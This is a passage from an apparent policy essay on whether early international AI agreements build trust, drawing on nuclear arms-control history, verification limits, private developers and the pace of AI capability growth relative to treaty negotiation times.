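AI has no obvious equivalent of the solar companies. Auditors and makers of secure chips would profit from stricter rules, but they are small compared with the developers and don't sell a substitute for the restricted product. The experiments suggest that if governments reach an agreement on AI and nuclear launch, they or the campaigners should say plainly that it does nothing about self-copying systems or superintelligence. Saying so takes almost no effort and may prevent some of the crowding out.

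### Why trust is harder to build over AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common reservations in these works are that private companies dominate AI, that software is hard to monitor, that AI develops very quickly, and that governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz still considers the analogy useful, partly because knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The four differences affect the claim that early agreements build trust in different ways.

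Weak monitoring is the most obvious reason an agreement may build little trust. In the first table, seeing B comply raised A's trust from 0.40 to 0.76 when an untrustworthy state would comply only 20% of the time, assuming A would notice every breach. If A would notice only half of all breaches, seeing none raises its trust to just 0.52. If A would notice one in ten, its trust rises to only 0.42. A demanding agreement that nobody can check therefore builds hardly more trust than an agreement that demands nothing.

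Some researchers in the review are more hopeful. Baker argues that the problem could shrink to a size nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on physical things such as chips and prepare the methods in advance. But chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Hardware controls may also do little to contain a trained model once someone has released it, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent.

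Private developers make a breach harder to interpret. In Kydd's model a state decides whether to comply, but an American or Chinese company could break an AI limit without its government's knowledge. Suppose this lowers a trustworthy government's compliance rate from 95% to 70%, while an untrustworthy one still complies 20% of the time. After a breach, A's trust then falls to 0.20 instead of 0.04. This gives an agreement some protection from being wrecked by a single accident, but it also lets a dishonest government blame a company for a breach the government ordered. Each side would need to see how the other polices its developers, as well as whether a breach occurs.

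Governments don't share a view of the danger, which limits the model. An honest government may still not want a ban if it thinks the risk of superintelligence is exaggerated. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers understand what stability in AI would mean.

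Technical cooperation might help create that understanding, but it needs some trust first. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that more complex safety technology required closer contact and more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing a list of known AI hazards would therefore be a more realistic start than working together on the internal safeguards of an advanced model.

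### Negotiating time and AI progress

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

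The table applies two of these rates to the time that some earlier agreements took, and to the schedule for the autonomous weapons talks.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4.2 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate missile offer to signed treaty, 1987 | 9 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Negotiating the climate convention | 15 | 12 times | 4 times |
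| New autonomous weapons mandate, 2027–2028 | 24 | 50 times | 11 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 140 times | 20 times |
| 1987 missile treaty to START | 44 | 1,400 times | 80 times |

The larger numbers are arithmetic, not forecasts. Progress may slow, and METR already considers its measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks. Handling tasks ten times as long also does not make a model ten times as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, the systems in use when negotiations ended would be very different from those in use when they began.

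This matters much more for some red lines than for others. Unlike a rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon, a limit on computing power becomes outdated as the systems improve, so it needs a quick way to change the numbers, as the Montreal Protocol had.

The speed of AI development also affects how trust can grow. A government relying on yearly reports would have received three or four in the 44 months between the missile treaty and START. An AI agreement meant to prepare for a harder one would need checks every few weeks, so that each side could build a record of compliance before the technology changed.

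The effect on public pressure is less clear. Fallout took years to return to the news after the 1963 test ban, if it ever did, whereas new AI systems are likely to cause new incidents within months. A weak agreement on AI might therefore relieve pressure only briefly. Whether pressure would return soon enough depends on the red line. Governments can tighten a rule on cyberattacks after a serious attack, but a ban on superintelligence has to be in force before anyone builds it.
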